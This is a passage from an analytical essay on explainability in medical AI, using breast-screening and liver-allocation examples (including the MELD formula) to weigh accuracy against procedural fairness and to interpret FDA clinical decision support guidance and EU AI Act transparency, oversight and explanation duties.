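Breast screening is a good example for London's argument. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* describes a Boston hospital that ran all of its 50,000 screening mammograms a year through a deep-learning model and gave the results to the radiologist. Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* describes a model from Google and Imperial College London that did better than a single doctor and as well as pairs of doctors, although nobody could readily say which patterns it had learned.

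At six cancers per 1,000 women, 50,000 mammograms a year include about 300 cancers. A readable model that found 85 percent of them instead of 88 percent would miss nine more, and its readability would not help those nine women. If the model wrongly flags a woman, a further scan or a biopsy can check the result without anyone knowing the model's reasons.

Women whom the model wrongly clears get no such check, so their cancers may go undetected until the next screening or until symptoms appear. The hospital therefore has to follow up negative results too. It should also compare results between groups, such as women with dense and less dense breasts, because a good average can hide poor results in one group.

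I assumed the three-point gap behind the nine extra missed cancers, and a hospital would have to measure the real one. Published comparisons may not help much. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 18.8 percent of studies included any form of explanation. Models in these studies outlined tumours slightly better than models in the others, with an average overlap score of 0.916 compared with 0.891, but the difference could easily be chance. Most of them also added a heat map after the prediction, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so the comparison is of little use for estimating how much less accurate a readable model would be.

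### Example: ranking patients for a liver

Rueda and colleagues argue that patients are owed something different when organs are scarce, because a liver that goes to one patient is lost to everyone else on the waiting list. They accept that accuracy matters for outcome-oriented justice, which concerns how much good each organ does. But procedural justice concerns whether the way of deciding is fair, and it requires that someone can answer for the decision, that people can check it for bias, and that its grounds are open. On this view, an opaque score can be unfair even if it saves more lives, because patients are owed reasons that show a decision about their health isn't arbitrary.

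MELD, a long-established score for ranking patients by urgency, shows what openness allows. Its original formula is

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin and creatinine are measured in the blood in milligrams per decilitre, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 has a MELD score of 22. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, but it also depends on muscle. A woman with equally damaged kidneys but less muscle might have a creatinine of 1.2. With the same bilirubin and INR, she would score 20 and be placed further down the waiting list. A reader can find the cause in the formula, and a later version, MELD 3.0, adds points for women. If the score were opaque, researchers could still learn from waiting-list deaths that women were worse off, but not which input was responsible.

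Accuracy also cannot determine whom the score should favour, even when a model predicts survival perfectly. Suppose patient A would live one more year without a liver transplant and ten with one, while patient B would live 0.1 years without and six with. B's need is more urgent, but A would gain 9 years from the transplant, compared with 5.9 for B.

A defender of opaque models can answer that the transplant authority should make this choice openly and use the model only for the predictions. The authority could publish the rule "rank patients by predicted years gained" and tell B that the prediction was 5.9 years. B would know the rule but could not tell whether a biased pattern in the training data had lowered the figure. The public may also care less about this than Rueda and colleagues do, since the citizens' juries overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation for kidney matching. But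 a policy that the public would accept may still be unfair to the patient who doesn't get the kidney.

Choosing a readable model for allocation may sacrifice little accuracy. Allocation scores mostly use blood tests, age and other data in tables, and Rudin argues that readable models often come close to the best opaque ones on such data. Rueda and colleagues want to judge allocation by "comprehensive outcomes", which include the fairness of the process as well as the results. The case for a readable score would be strong if an opaque one saved only one or two more patients in 1,000, but their argument would be much harder to accept if it saved 50 more.

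Even a readable score might not give patients the information they want. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. For example, someone refused a liver transplant may care more about what could change the decision than about the formula behind the score.

### The rule in the United States

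US law does not generally require medical AI to explain itself, but explanation can determine how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Under a law of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and sets out how the agency reads them:

- the software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart recordings;
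- it works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement;
- the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any condition remains a device, and the FDA can require a review before it is sold. The conditions are law, although the guidance is not binding.

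For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers name the software's inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and describe the data behind it. The software should also show the user relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. The guidance lists AI among the acceptable methods, so it does not seem to require a model whose every step a person can follow. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition no matter how good its explanation is, because the clinician has no time to review it.

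One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail it expects from developers. A program reads a patient's records, including the written mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer states the purpose and the intended users, and says that the training data came from 100,000 cases at 10 sites. The program still counts as a device because the developer has not properly disclosed the inputs or the make-up of the data, and clinicians cannot see which variables most influenced the advice.

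Of the two examples above, the tool that analyses the mammogram itself fails the first condition, so no explanation could exempt it. For organs, the nearest case in the guidance is software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software if it meets the other conditions. It is a matter of interpretation whether that policy would extend to a score that ranks patients for a liver, because such a score might direct the decision instead of informing it, and organ offers can be urgent.

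This leniency towards software that gives a single recommendation is part of a wider loosening of FDA oversight. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) reports that the January changes let more products reach the market without FDA review.

### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, and medical AI can fall into this category in two ways. It can be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment under device law (Annex I). It can also have a use on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential services such as health care.

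Under *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the system must be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop it. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), someone significantly harmed by a decision has the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements.

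The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the first two duties. The start dates are now:

| Duty | Medical devices (Annex I) | Listed uses (Annex III) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, Article 13 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight, Article 14 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation, Article 86 | None under this article | 2 August 2026, but with uncertain effect |

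Article 86 therefore gives a woman no right to an explanation when an AI device analyses her mammogram, unless that use also appears in Annex III. An emergency patient whom an AI system sorts by urgency may have that right. It is less clear whether a patient ranked by a liver-allocation score has it, because that depends on whether ranking patients for an organ is interpreted as deciding their eligibility for health care.

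The effect of Article 86 today is also open to interpretation. It lies outside the postponed sections, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 is unchanged. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. For systems already in use by then, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these provisions give Article 86 little force for now.

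The European Commission could also reduce the duties on medical devices. By 2 August 2027 it must specify the areas where it will limit duties because product law already gives equal protection. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the affected areas.

### Whether a probability or a rationale would be enough

None of these rules mentions decision models, which return only probabilities, or addresses whether a written rationale is faithful. The answers in the table are therefore interpretations, and a regulator or court could disagree with them.

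| Rule | Probability from a decision model | Rationale of unknown faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| US independent review | Probably not by itself | Doubtful |
| Article 13 | Possibly, with good documentation | Not by itself |
| Article 14 | Probably, if staff know its limits and can override it | Not by itself |
| Article 86 | Possibly, if the hospital explains the decision | Only if it gives the real grounds |

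Under the US rule, a bare probability has the same fault as the mammogram program, because the clinician cannot see which variables influenced it. A rationale names some variables, but if they had no influence, the clinician is not reviewing the basis of the advice. The FDA suggests that developers may need to test whether users can review that basis, but such a test could miss an unfaithful rationale because users may still understand it. If the software fails the condition, the developer can still sell it by meeting the rules for devices.

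Article 13 requires an "appropriate" degree of transparency. A calibrated probability might meet that standard if the hospital knows how accurate the model is and for which patients. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's introductory text, supports a stricter reading because it states that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Under Article 14, a rationale could even be a drawback if it makes staff less willing to overrule a wrong answer.

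Article 86 places the duty to explain on the hospital, so the model need not write the explanation. A hospital could tell a triage patient that a model estimated a low risk, that a nurse agreed after checking particular symptoms, and that the patient therefore had to wait. It is unclear whether the hospital must also say why the model's estimate was low. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, a probability alone would often be inadequate, and an unfaithful rationale could lead the patient to dispute reasons that played no part in the decision.
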